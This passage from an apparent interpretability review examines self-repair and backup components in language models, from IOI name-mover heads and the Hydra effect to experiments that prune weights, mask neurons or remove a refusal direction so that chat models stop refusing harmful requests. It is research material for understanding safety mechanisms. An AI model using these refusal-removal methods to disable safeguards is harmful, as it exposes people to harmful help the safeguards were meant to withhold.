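| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name. They depend on the duplicate-token and induction heads, which detect the repetition in different ways. This explains why those two are the only purely redundant pair in the table. The result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that OR gates mostly join heads with the same function.

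Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but on average, pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads both score higher for synergy than for redundancy. Taking the largest value over many settings also tends to inflate both scores. None of the eight documented backups was among the ten heads, so the experiment covers redundancy within the main circuit but not the relation between name movers and backups. It does show that even this circuit, the standard example of redundancy, contains many heads that depend on each other.

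### Induction in other models

IOI in GPT-2 small is the only circuit with a documented set of backups, so tests on other tasks and models have to use less direct evidence. Gong and colleagues tried to complete the induction circuits of eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, covering six architectures. In all eight, adding the heads that co-ablation selected worked better than adding the same number of random heads. However, simply adding each model's next induction heads worked at least as well in three of them. In those three, a researcher could have guessed the missing heads from the heads' normal behaviour, without removing anything.

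They also checked whether co-ablation predicts repair for other parts of the circuit. After removing a group of heads, they froze each remaining head in turn and recorded how much more of the behaviour disappeared. They did this for name movers and S-inhibition heads on IOI, and for induction and duplicate-token heads on repeated text. The co-ablation ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method finds the IOI backups well but is little help in identifying which heads carry out the repair elsewhere.

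Rushing and Nanda note anecdotally that induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair at all. The model could still predict the right token after losing one head if the implementation is distributed, with several induction heads each adding to that token's logit.

### Factual recall and the Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers instead of single heads. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual statements that stop just before the answer, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For every prompt, they took each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn and replaced its output with its output on 15 other prompts. They tracked the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability.

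McGrath et al. expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes what the layer writes to the output and may also disrupt later layers. In most layers the total effect was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

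Across all the prompts, when a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage, but those layers had almost no direct effect for later layers to restore. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate.

The 70% figure combines two kinds of change. Some later attention layers added more to the answer's logit, and late MLP layers that normally push down the most likely token pushed it down less. The balance between the two shifted with depth, and nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers when layer 23 was ablated. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed. Self-repair therefore looks most regular at the layer where it involves the least replacement of the lost contribution.

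Many components add to the answer in factual recall, as Chughtai and colleagues describe, but the Hydra effect means that some of them also adjust when another is missing. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers, so their results do not show whether one head in layer 20 took over or several did, or whether the same heads respond to different facts.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts and IOI sentences are unusual text, and removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text. Their main example was the open model Pythia-1B. They ran it on a million tokens from its training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They repeated the experiment in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. A typical head matters on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of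 tokens where each head had the largest direct effect.

Many heads in the later layers underwent self-repair, but the amount varied between tokens. Ablating a head might remove its full direct effect on one token and none of it on another. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. For certain heads with large direct effects, such as head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect barely predicted the effect of ablation.

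This noise could arise partly because the causes of self-repair vary by token, and partly because the substituted output comes from random text that may happen to help or hurt. McGrath and colleagues had already found that results varied considerably with the prompt they took the substitute from.

However, repair was incomplete on average, which makes important components easier to find in circuit searches. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head can lose much of its measured effect to self-repair and still stand out. Searches are more likely to miss borderline components, or components used in narrow tasks where repair is nearly perfect. IOI may be one of those tasks, which would make it a poor guide to how much repair to expect in general.

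### Animacy: no compact backup

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* tested GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on pairs of unfinished sentences. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for a thing or event. The score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred inanimate nouns. For each model, the researchers kept the pairs it distinguished correctly, a little under half of the total, and used them to search for a circuit.

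Restoring 85% of the behaviour required 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models, so these circuits are larger and more spread out than the one for IOI. They were still fragile, because removing the 20 highest-ranked connections cut the faithfulness score below 0.1 in every model, while removing other groups of 20 had no comparable effect. When the researchers deleted either these 20 connections or the whole circuit and searched again, they found no strong backup.

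A behaviour can thus involve many components and still depend on a bottleneck. However, a bottleneck near the input can hide redundancy in later layers. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer and carries information about the verb, the only word that differs between the two sentences. Cutting it may stop the model from distinguishing "examined" from "blinded". Every later pathway would then fail for lack of information, including any that could back each other up. A better test for backups would leave the verb's representation intact and remove the later MLP layers that turn it into a preference for people or things.

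### Causes of self-repair

The best-understood cause is copy suppression. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, written as head 10.7. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of what the head does on ordinary text.

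In IOI, the same behaviour works against the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, suppress it. Without the name movers there is less to suppress, so the two heads lower the prediction by less. They accounted for 39% of the repair, which McDougall and colleagues calculated by dividing the change in the two heads' contributions by the total change in everything after the name movers.

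The backup heads attend less to "Mary" while a name mover is copying it. After the name movers are ablated, the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it themselves, which raises the margin. The suppressing heads also raise the margin, but they do so by suppressing "Mary" less.

| | If the name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing heads | They attend to it more | Lowers its logit |
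| Backup heads | They attend to it less | Raises its logit |

McDougall and colleagues could explain only part of what triggers these changes. Erasing the residual stream direction that represents the predicted name from the name movers' output hardly affected most of the backup heads, although the researchers had expected the heads to respond to that direction. Most of the backups must therefore respond to some other signal.

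Normalization causes repair without any component responding. Let S be the factor by which the model divides the residual stream before computing the logits, and S′ the same factor after the ablation. If no later component changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the removed head contributed 0.5. If the ablation makes S 2% larger than S′, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, how often normalization boosted the remaining logits depended on the ablation method. On the tokens where the head mattered most, this happened 91% of the time with resample ablation and every time with zero ablation.

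Normalization explains little of the repair by the IOI backup heads. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors at their original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Other heads lost more of their growth, so co-ablation's score rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

Anti-erasure, in which ablation removes a subtraction that a later component had been making, often comes from a small number of neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron in the final MLP layer offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Which neuron did so depended on the text. When they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, the neuron that most often ranked among the ten largest contributors did so on only 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair. A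 short list of repairing neurons compiled from one set of prompts therefore can't be expected to hold for another.

None of this explains why training would produce backups for failures that never occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break a component, which would reward models that can do without it. Rushing and Nanda prefer the idea that each layer corrects the errors left in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. If no head has moved the name yet, the next capable head will do it. They gave the IOI backups the input that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names. They also found heads in GPT-2 medium that write less of their usual output when that output is already in the stream. On this view, self-repair is a side effect of how the model normally works, though Rushing and Nanda note that this view fits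 poorly with tasks that need several steps in a fixed order.

### Standing opposition or dormant backup?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, and that a component which seems to switch on after an ablation was already responding to the ablated part in the intact model. Ablation cannot reveal this because it compares only two states, so they varied the strength of the signal.

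Their main task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. They matched each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. They set the neuron to

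(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is halfway between the two statements and so carries no information about which is true, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. At each setting of λ they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict, by replacing its activation with the one it had on the partner statement. They found that the contribution followed a straight line,

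E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict more strongly the more the core supports it. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B appears to repair an ablation while still working against the correct answer. On true statements, its effect on the margin for the correct verdict fits the line E = −0.33 − 0.73λ. The neuron lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 0.33 when the core is neutral (λ = 0), so an ablation study would measure 0.73 of self-repair. The neuron raises the margin only when λ falls below about −0.45, where the core already favours the wrong answer.

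Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 counterweights and 16 relays had a slope reliably different from zero. That ratio may not be typical, because they chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes they checked.

They then applied the method to IOI, using two of the three name movers as the core and swapping the two names to make each pair of prompts. Ten heads of the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Two others barely responded. The last, head 11.10, gave a curve, apparently because it receives the signal through head 10.7. When the researchers fixed head 10.7 along with the name movers, the curve became a line.

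Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The steepest slope among the seven backup heads tested was −0.13, and their slopes add up to −0.32. A noticeable part of the apparent backup behaviour in IOI therefore comes from a suppressing head having less to suppress, which agrees with McDougall and colleagues.

Calling the relationship a law overstates the evidence that it is linear. The fitted lines predicted contributions at the held-out values λ = ½ and λ = −½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. But those values lie between the fitted points, where any smooth curve would do reasonably well. As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the alignment between the core's output weights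 and a component's input weights predicts the steepness of that component's slope, but not its sign. This suggests that the coupling is a fixed property of the model, but the same would be true of a dormant backup, because its wiring also exists before anyone removes the primary component.

A straight line does not rule out dormant backups either. In Gong and colleagues' example for their first proposition, the primary path has strength q and a working backup supplies 1 − q. They considered only q = 1 and q = 0. If the same formula holds in between, the backup's contribution is zero in the intact model and rises steadily as the primary path weakens. That is a straight line with a negative slope, so under the law, a dormant backup would count as a counterweight.

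The difference is where the line starts. Suppose a primary head adds 1 to the margin, and a later component restores 0.7 of that when the head is ablated.

| Contribution to the margin | Counterweight | Gradual backup | Switching backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later component, primary head intact | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Later component, primary head at half strength | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0 or 0.7 |
| Later component, primary head removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
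| Both together, primary head intact | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together, primary head removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In every column, the margin falls by 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. But only the two backups make the behaviour redundant, because they still produce most of it after the removal, while the counterweight produces none.

McGrath and colleagues drew a similar distinction in a toy model, between a component that subtracts an earlier one's output and a component that stays inactive until the earlier one fails. GPT-2 small seems to contain both counterweights and something close to gradual backups. Head 10.7 opposes the correct name in the intact model. The eight documented backups together support that name by 0.57 and later by 1.68, so "opposition being released" describes them poorly, even if their response turns out to be perfectly linear. There is less evidence that a hidden part suddenly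 switches on, since Gong and colleagues found that the backups respond more strongly as more name movers are removed, which looks gradual.

The dose experiments could still miss an abrupt switch, for two reasons. First, the fitted points are averages, over 300 pairs of prompts for IOI. If a backup switched on abruptly, but at a different strength for each prompt, the average would rise smoothly. Second, the experiments change which name the name movers write but keep what their outputs for the two names have in common. A backup that responds to whether any name has been copied, regardless of which, would probably respond little to this change. This may partly explain why the backups' slopes are so small compared with the rise that Gong and colleagues measured, although the two teams also removed different heads and measured contributions differently.

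One could distinguish these accounts by reducing the name movers' whole output in small steps, from full strength to zero, and recording each later head's contribution on each prompt separately. A counterweight's contribution would start below zero and rise towards it. A gradual backup's contribution would start near zero and rise from the first step, while a switching backup's would stay flat and then jump. Freezing the later heads cannot distinguish these cases, because it blocks the repair in all of them. A quicker check is to remove only the later head from the intact model. The margin should rise if the head is a counterweight and stay the same if it is a dormant backup.

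## Experiments that remove or isolate the components behind refusal

Refusal has no single correct token to score, so researchers usually change something inside the model, give it harmful requests, and count how many it still refuses. Most look for a set of components whose removal stops refusal. Finding one shows that nothing outside the set could replace it on those prompts. It shows much less about whether components within the set can back each other up, because the experiment disables them all at once.

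### Small sets whose removal stops refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for individual weights that matter for refusal but not for ordinary use in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. For each weight, they used gradients to estimate how much the model's loss would change if the weight were set to zero, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then removed the weights that scored high on the first set but not on the second. Removing about 3% of the model's weights this way raised the share of harmful requests it did not refuse from 0 to over 90%, with little effect on its average accuracy on six ordinary language tasks, so these weights were necessary for refusal. Refusal was isolated less well when they chose the top-scoring weights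 without regard to ordinary use, or chose attention heads whose activations best separated harmful from harmless requests.

This is some evidence against strong backups. A gradient-based search should miss dormant backups, leaving them in place to maintain refusal. But 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights spread over the whole network, and removing that many could also damage backups the search never identified. Wei and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked the usual refusal phrases, but such an answer may not give harmful help. Freezing the 3% did not prevent fine-tuning from undoing refusal, possibly because training can create new pathways around the frozen weights.

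Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, tested isolation as well as removal, using versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They define a neuron as a single row of a weight matrix in an MLP layer. They trained an on/off mask over all the neurons together, instead of scoring them one at a time. The training aimed to select a small set of neurons that would produce refusals to harmful requests by itself, while the rest of the model would comply. Each of the resulting circuits held less than 1% of the model's parameters.

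With the attention layers left on and all MLP neurons outside the circuit switched off, each model refused every harmful request in the test. The intact models refused only 48%, 35% and 16% of the same requests, since most of them had no safety training. The circuits are not faithful in Wang and colleagues' sense, because they produce refusals far more often than the intact models do. The test included no harmless requests, so a damaged network that refuses everything would also have scored 100%. With attention on, the circuits are sufficient to produce refusals, but it is unclear whether they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

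The removal test is more informative because it has a control. Yu and colleagues removed each circuit from its model and, separately, removed the same number of random neurons from each weight matrix. The table shows what share of the harmful requests in a different benchmark each version refused.

| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
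| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 0.63% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B (instruction-tuned) | 36% | 0.63% | 42% |

With 159 prompts, 0.63% is a single refusal. The random removal is only one draw per model, but it shows how much general damage can contribute. In Qwen, it cut refusals by more than half and raised the share of harmful answers from 33% to 64%, over half the increase caused by removing the circuit, which raised the share to 89%. In the other two models, it had little effect on harmful answers or slightly reduced them.

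These circuits may contain backups. The training penalized every refusal by the rest of the model, so the circuit should have absorbed any component that could still produce a refusal, including every input to an OR gate. To find out whether a circuit is one mechanism or several interchangeable ones, researchers would have to remove parts of it and see which parts are enough to produce refusals.

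Yu and colleagues do report one result as evidence of redundancy. When they repeated the search several times on the same version of Llama-3-8B, they found circuits that could each produce refusals alone but overlapped by only 26% on average. This figure is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either, so two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons. Two random sets this small would overlap by less than 1%.

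If the repeated circuits also pass the removal test, meaning that removing one stops refusal, they cannot be full backups for each other. About 59% of the other circuit would remain, but that would not be enough to produce refusal without the shared neurons. The two IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* showed a similar pattern. Removing only the shared neurons, and then only the unshared ones, would show whether refusal depends on a common core.

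### What greedy elimination excludes

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, studied much larger units, whole attention and MLP layers, in four instruction-tuned models. They steered layers rather than removing them, which means they subtracted only the part of a layer's output that lies along the refusal direction. They measured this direction at one point in the model and asked how many of the components upstream of that point they had to steer to match the effect of steering the residual stream itself.

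The second column of the table shows the number of components needed. The other columns compare three edits with the full edit by the share of harmful requests the model answered. One edit covers the selected components, one covers only the components the search excluded, and one is a control that uses a randomly rotated direction.

| Model | Components selected | Selected only | Excluded only | Random direction |
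|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 (48%) | 88% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 (38%) | 97% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (29%) | 101% | 17.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 91% | 34.6% | 10.8% |

Editing the selected components was enough to suppress most refusals. On most of these prompts, the unedited components, including those in later layers, did not restore refusal, which is evidence against strong backups outside the selected set.

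The excluded components had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi but a noticeable one in Mistral and Qwen. Siu and colleagues suggest that Mistral and Qwen encode refusal more redundantly. Baselines probably explain part of the difference. The random direction, a control that should do almost nothing, also scored around 11% in Mistral and Qwen, presumably because these models answer some harmful requests without any edit. The excluded components scored about 7 points above this control in Mistral and 24 points above it in Qwen.

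The remaining difference depends on the search, which is a greedy elimination. It starts with every upstream component edited, then repeatedly restores the one whose restoration reduces the effect least, and stops when restoring another would reduce the effect by more than five percentage points. To see which components this selects, suppose that three components write along the refusal direction and that the model refuses only if enough of them are unedited.

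| | One unedited component is enough | Two are needed | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits needed to stop refusal | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Components the search excludes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Does editing only the excluded ones stop refusal? | No | No | Yes |

The first column is an OR gate, with full backups. Sparing any component brings refusal back, so the search has to select all three. The last column is an AND gate, with no backups. The search selects one component and excludes two, but selecting either of the others instead would have worked equally well. A large effect from excluded components is therefore a sign that refusal depends on them, which makes it more fragile. The four models fit this reading. The excluded components had the most effect in Qwen and Mistral, which also had the smallest share of components that needed editing.

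The same reasoning applies to the start of the search, when nearly every component was edited. In all four models, leaving any single component unedited barely weakened the edit's effect on refusal. Siu and colleagues describe this as extreme redundancy, but the redundancy is in the edit, which covered more components than it needed to suppress refusal. If any one component could sustain refusal alone, leaving it unedited would have restored refusal. The exception would be a backup component that gets its information about harm from the refusal direction, because the edits to earlier components would have cut off its input.

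The selected components account for only 50–63% of the refusal direction, and many small contributions from the excluded ones make up the rest. Refusal therefore seems to be spread across many components and to stop once enough of their combined contribution is removed. The selection is also partly arbitrary, because two or more candidates were practically tied at 55–73% of the steps in the second stage of pruning. When Siu and colleagues broke the ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every version of a model's set and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some, while the effect on test prompts varied by at most 2.8 points.

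They chose elimination because adding components one at a time would undervalue those that work only in combination. They also checked whether the edits damaged general abilities. In Phi-4-mini, editing every upstream component lowered the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, by 22 percentage points. Editing only the selected components, and only about half of their output dimensions, lowered it by 2 points.

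### Features that are silent until others are ablated

The most direct evidence of dormant backups comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), which studied SAE features in the residual streams of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, the study started from features that point roughly along the refusal direction and pruned them to a small set whose ablation made the model comply. Over all prompts, these sets contained 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in LLaMA. Ablating them led to harmful answers on 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in LLaMA. Ablating the same number of random active features did so on five prompts in Gemma and none in LLaMA.

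Many of the features in these sets (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in LLaMA) were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Setting an inactive feature to zero should change nothing, but when Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, the number of harmful answers fell by nearly two-thirds in Gemma (from about 284 to 103) and by more than a third in LLaMA (from about 603 to 372). Some inactive features probably switch on once the active ones are removed, and then help to restore refusal.

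To check this, they ablated only the active features and recorded what the silent ones did. In LLaMA, 74% of the silent features became active on the fixed tokens of the prompt format, and about 97% of those did so on the token that marks the beginning of the text. That is a strange place for a backup, because a position in these models can draw only on earlier positions, so a feature that becomes active on the first token can't be responding to anything harmful in the request that follows. It may matter because later positions draw on the first token, or because the ablation has pushed that position into an unusual state. An autoencoder could also represent the altered activation with different features even if no component had compensated for the ablation.

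The results from Gemma are more convincing. The silent features switched on at a wider range of tokens, and the first token accounted for only 16% of their activity. When the researchers forced these features on during harmless requests, the model began to warn of harm, and at higher strengths it refused. In LLaMA, the same test produced only garbled text with an occasional "no". Some of the features therefore seem to promote refusal, at least in Gemma.

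The control with random active features confirms that the sets are not arbitrary, but it does not test the silent features. A better control would replace the silent features in each set with other silent features chosen at random. The number of silent features is also uncertain. The search began with all candidates ablated, then restored them in random blocks of five and selected a block if restoring it changed the model's prediction enough. This can include irrelevant features that shared a block with an important one. It can also miss real backups, because features stay restored after their turn, and restoring a backup has little effect if its partner is already back. Prakash and colleagues selected only features that passed in three different random orders, which makes such misses more likely.

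A statistical model of pairwise interactions between features then identified a second group related to the first. In LLaMA, ablating the second group alone produced harmful answers on 330 of 372 prompts, and the features of the first group that stayed active lost 81% of their activation. The two groups probably work in series, because an independent backup would have kept the model refusing. In Gemma, ablating the second group alone produced harmful answers on only 8 prompts and did not weaken the first group.

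### Many ways to install refusal

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, instead made models refuse more. They looked for rows of the attention and MLP weight matrices that push the model towards complying with harmful requests more than with harmless ones, and set those rows to zero. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, this raised the refusal rate for requests about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of matched harmless requests.

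The choice of rows within each layer mattered. As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. Zeroing the chosen rows gave a refusal rate of 81% for hate and 77% for medical requests, compared with 27% and 0.3% for random rows. The edits also raised refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and the edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 22 to 34 percentage points. The edits for medical and legal requests had to remove so many rows that most of these edits ruined the model's general ability.

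Two standard attribution methods, which estimate each row's influence on the output in different ways, selected very different rows. Their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3–6% in all four models tested, compared with 0.5% for rows chosen at random. Editing either set installed refusal. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a redundant subspace where many different edits can install it, and connect this to evidence that several independent directions carry refusal.

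This conclusion doesn't follow if redundancy means that refusal survives the loss of components. Suppose that a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds its compliance score. One component supplies the whole refusal score of 4, and ten rows each add 0.5 to the compliance score, for a total of 5, so the model complies. Removing any three of the ten rows lowers the compliance score to 3.5, and the model refuses. There are 120 possible sets of three rows, and many pairs of sets share no rows, so two methods could easily remove different rows and both make the model refuse. But refusal has no backup in this model, because removing the one refusal component ends it.

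The experiment therefore shows that refusal can be installed in many ways and that compliance can be disrupted at many points. Eswar and colleagues say they tested whether their edits were sufficient and specific, not whether any component was necessary. Testing redundancy would require removing the rows that one method identifies as promoting refusal and checking whether the rows found by the other method sustain it.

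### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

All these results depend on what counts as a refusal. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) searched for the MLP neurons behind refusal in Qwen3-4B. They scored each prompt by the average logit of words that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average for words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They ranked neurons by how strongly each affects this gap and how much its activation changes when misspellings disguise the harmful words. They then ablated the top 50 of the model's 350,208 MLP neurons.

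Ablating the 50 neurons reduced the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used for the search and by 57% on 200 new ones, whereas ablating 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the 50 neurons' activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one made the model refuse in all six cases tried, so these neurons were also sufficient to trigger a refusal.

The generated answers suggest otherwise. Across 520 harmful requests, the ablation changed the format of 80% of the answers. In 57% of all answers, the model stopped saying it was unable to help and instead warned that the request was illegal or unethical, without providing what the user had asked for. Another 18% were unclear, and some of these started on the requested story or article before changing course. Only three answers counted as complying, and those still included disclaimers. The neurons mostly determined how the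 model refused, and even ablating 500 of them did not remove the warnings.

A smaller test in the same paper appears to contradict this. With 50 neurons ablated, the model was counted as complying with 12 of 14 prompts it had previously refused. Liu and colleagues do not reconcile the two results. The smaller test used short answers and seems to have had only two categories, so it may have counted warnings as compliance. Phrase matching can cause the same problem. A list of refusal phrases that includes "I can't help with that" but not "this is illegal" would record most of the warnings as successful attacks, making it look as if refusal had been removed.

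Whether refusal is redundant in this model therefore depends on how refusal is defined. Use of the standard refusal formula depends heavily on a small set of neurons, but the model still withholds harmful help in another way when those neurons are removed. Liu and colleagues attribute the warnings to knowledge from pretraining carried by other parts of the network. They did not identify those parts, so it is unknown whether the ablation activates a dormant backup or just uncovers a tendency that was already there.

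Their measurements allow a rough estimate of self-repair in the refusal score. Based on the direct contributions of the 50 neurons, a linear version of the score should have fallen by 38.5, and it fell by 37.9, so later components made up for less than 2% of the loss. For factual recall, McGrath and colleagues found that later components made up for about 70% of the loss when they ablated middle layers. However, the neurons in Qwen3-4B are in the last fifth of the network, where few layers remain to compensate. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the top 50 neurons lowered the score by 11% more than predicted, so later components added to the damage.

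Liu and colleagues also checked whether the effects of individual neurons add up. For pairs of the most important neurons in Qwen3-4B, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by about 2% on average, which suggests that the implementation is distributed among those neurons. But the search selected neurons that are active in the intact model, so it could not have found dormant backups. And because neurons in the same layer can't respond to each other's removal, only pairs from different layers could reveal self-repair.

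The study comes close to a direct comparison with benchmark tasks, because it applied the same search to eight behaviours in one model and ablated 50 neurons for each.

| Behaviour in Qwen3-4B | Change in its logit gap |
|---|---|
| Refusal | −64% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | −80% |
| Factual recall, mathematics, code, language choice, tool use, step-by-step reasoning | 0% |

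Ablating 200 neurons identified for factual recall eliminated at most one of 16 answers. In this comparison, refusal was easier to disrupt than factual recall, the opposite of what we would expect if safety-relevant behaviours had more backups. Liu and colleagues propose that safety training concentrates a behaviour in a few MLP neurons when it has to override a tendency from pretraining, while the other behaviours rely mainly on attention. If so, the fact that ablation had little or no effect on the benchmark tasks does not show that they have backups. The search covers only MLP neurons, and it may have selected neurons that react to the task without producing the answer.

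The result for refusal also varies between models. Ablating 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, so rescaling may have offset part of the loss. But this normalization also makes the search for neurons less accurate, and Liu and colleagues report that on such models it can select neurons with no real influence. Holding the normalization factors fixed, as Gong and colleagues did for IOI, would show how much rescaling contributed to the lack of effect.

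## Measurements of the directions that carry refusal

Researchers can change the residual stream directly along a refusal direction instead of removing components. Many components can write along the same direction, so removing the direction tests something different from removing any one component.

### Estimating a refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers usually compare a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. At a given layer and token position,

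r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests),

where each activation is the whole residual stream vector. This is the difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 requests of each kind. They calculated r at every layer and at each token between the end of the request and the start of the answer. From these candidates they chose the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing other behaviour little.

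Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction r at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Removing the part of the residual stream that lies along r, at every layer and position, largely stopped them refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. The team concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Later researchers have qualified that conclusion while still using the method.

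Llama 2 was already an exception in the 2024 results. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B complied with 63% of the harmful requests in a standard test without a system prompt, but with only 4% when it had its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. The two smaller Llama 2 models showed the same pattern, while the Qwen models complied about as often with a system prompt as without one. Llama 2 may have a second way of refusing that doesn't need this direction, or the system prompt may change which direction represents refusal.

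### Why one direction works although many components write to it

The residual stream is a sum of outputs, so the amount of it that lies along any direction is also a sum. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1,

r̂ · (stream) = r̂ · (embedding) + sum over components of r̂ · (component's output).

Removing the direction throughout the model sets this total to zero, no matter how many components contributed to it. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total exceeds 1.

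| | One head | Three strong heads | Twenty weak heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each head | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Total along the direction | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Heads to remove before refusal stops | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Total after removing the direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model has no redundancy, the second has three interchangeable heads, and the third has a distributed implementation. All three would pass Arditi and colleagues' test. Passing it is evidence against backups in other directions, but not against backups among the components that write along r. Removing a whole set of components has the same limitation.

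OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, resembles the third column. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how specifically each of its attention heads writes along the refusal direction just before the answer begins. The leading head accounted for 11.7% of the total over all heads, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLP layers contributed 38% of what the model wrote along the direction. Yet removing this one direction from the model's weights lowered refusals of held-out harmful requests from 57.5% to zero. Siu and colleagues likewise found that many small contributions make up the refusal direction in four other models. The OLMo-3 counts come from the intact model, so they would not reflect dormant backups or self-repair.

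The same edit was less effective in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. In Llama, the direction therefore seems to overlap with what the model uses for moral judgement, and something else can still produce about half of the refusals.

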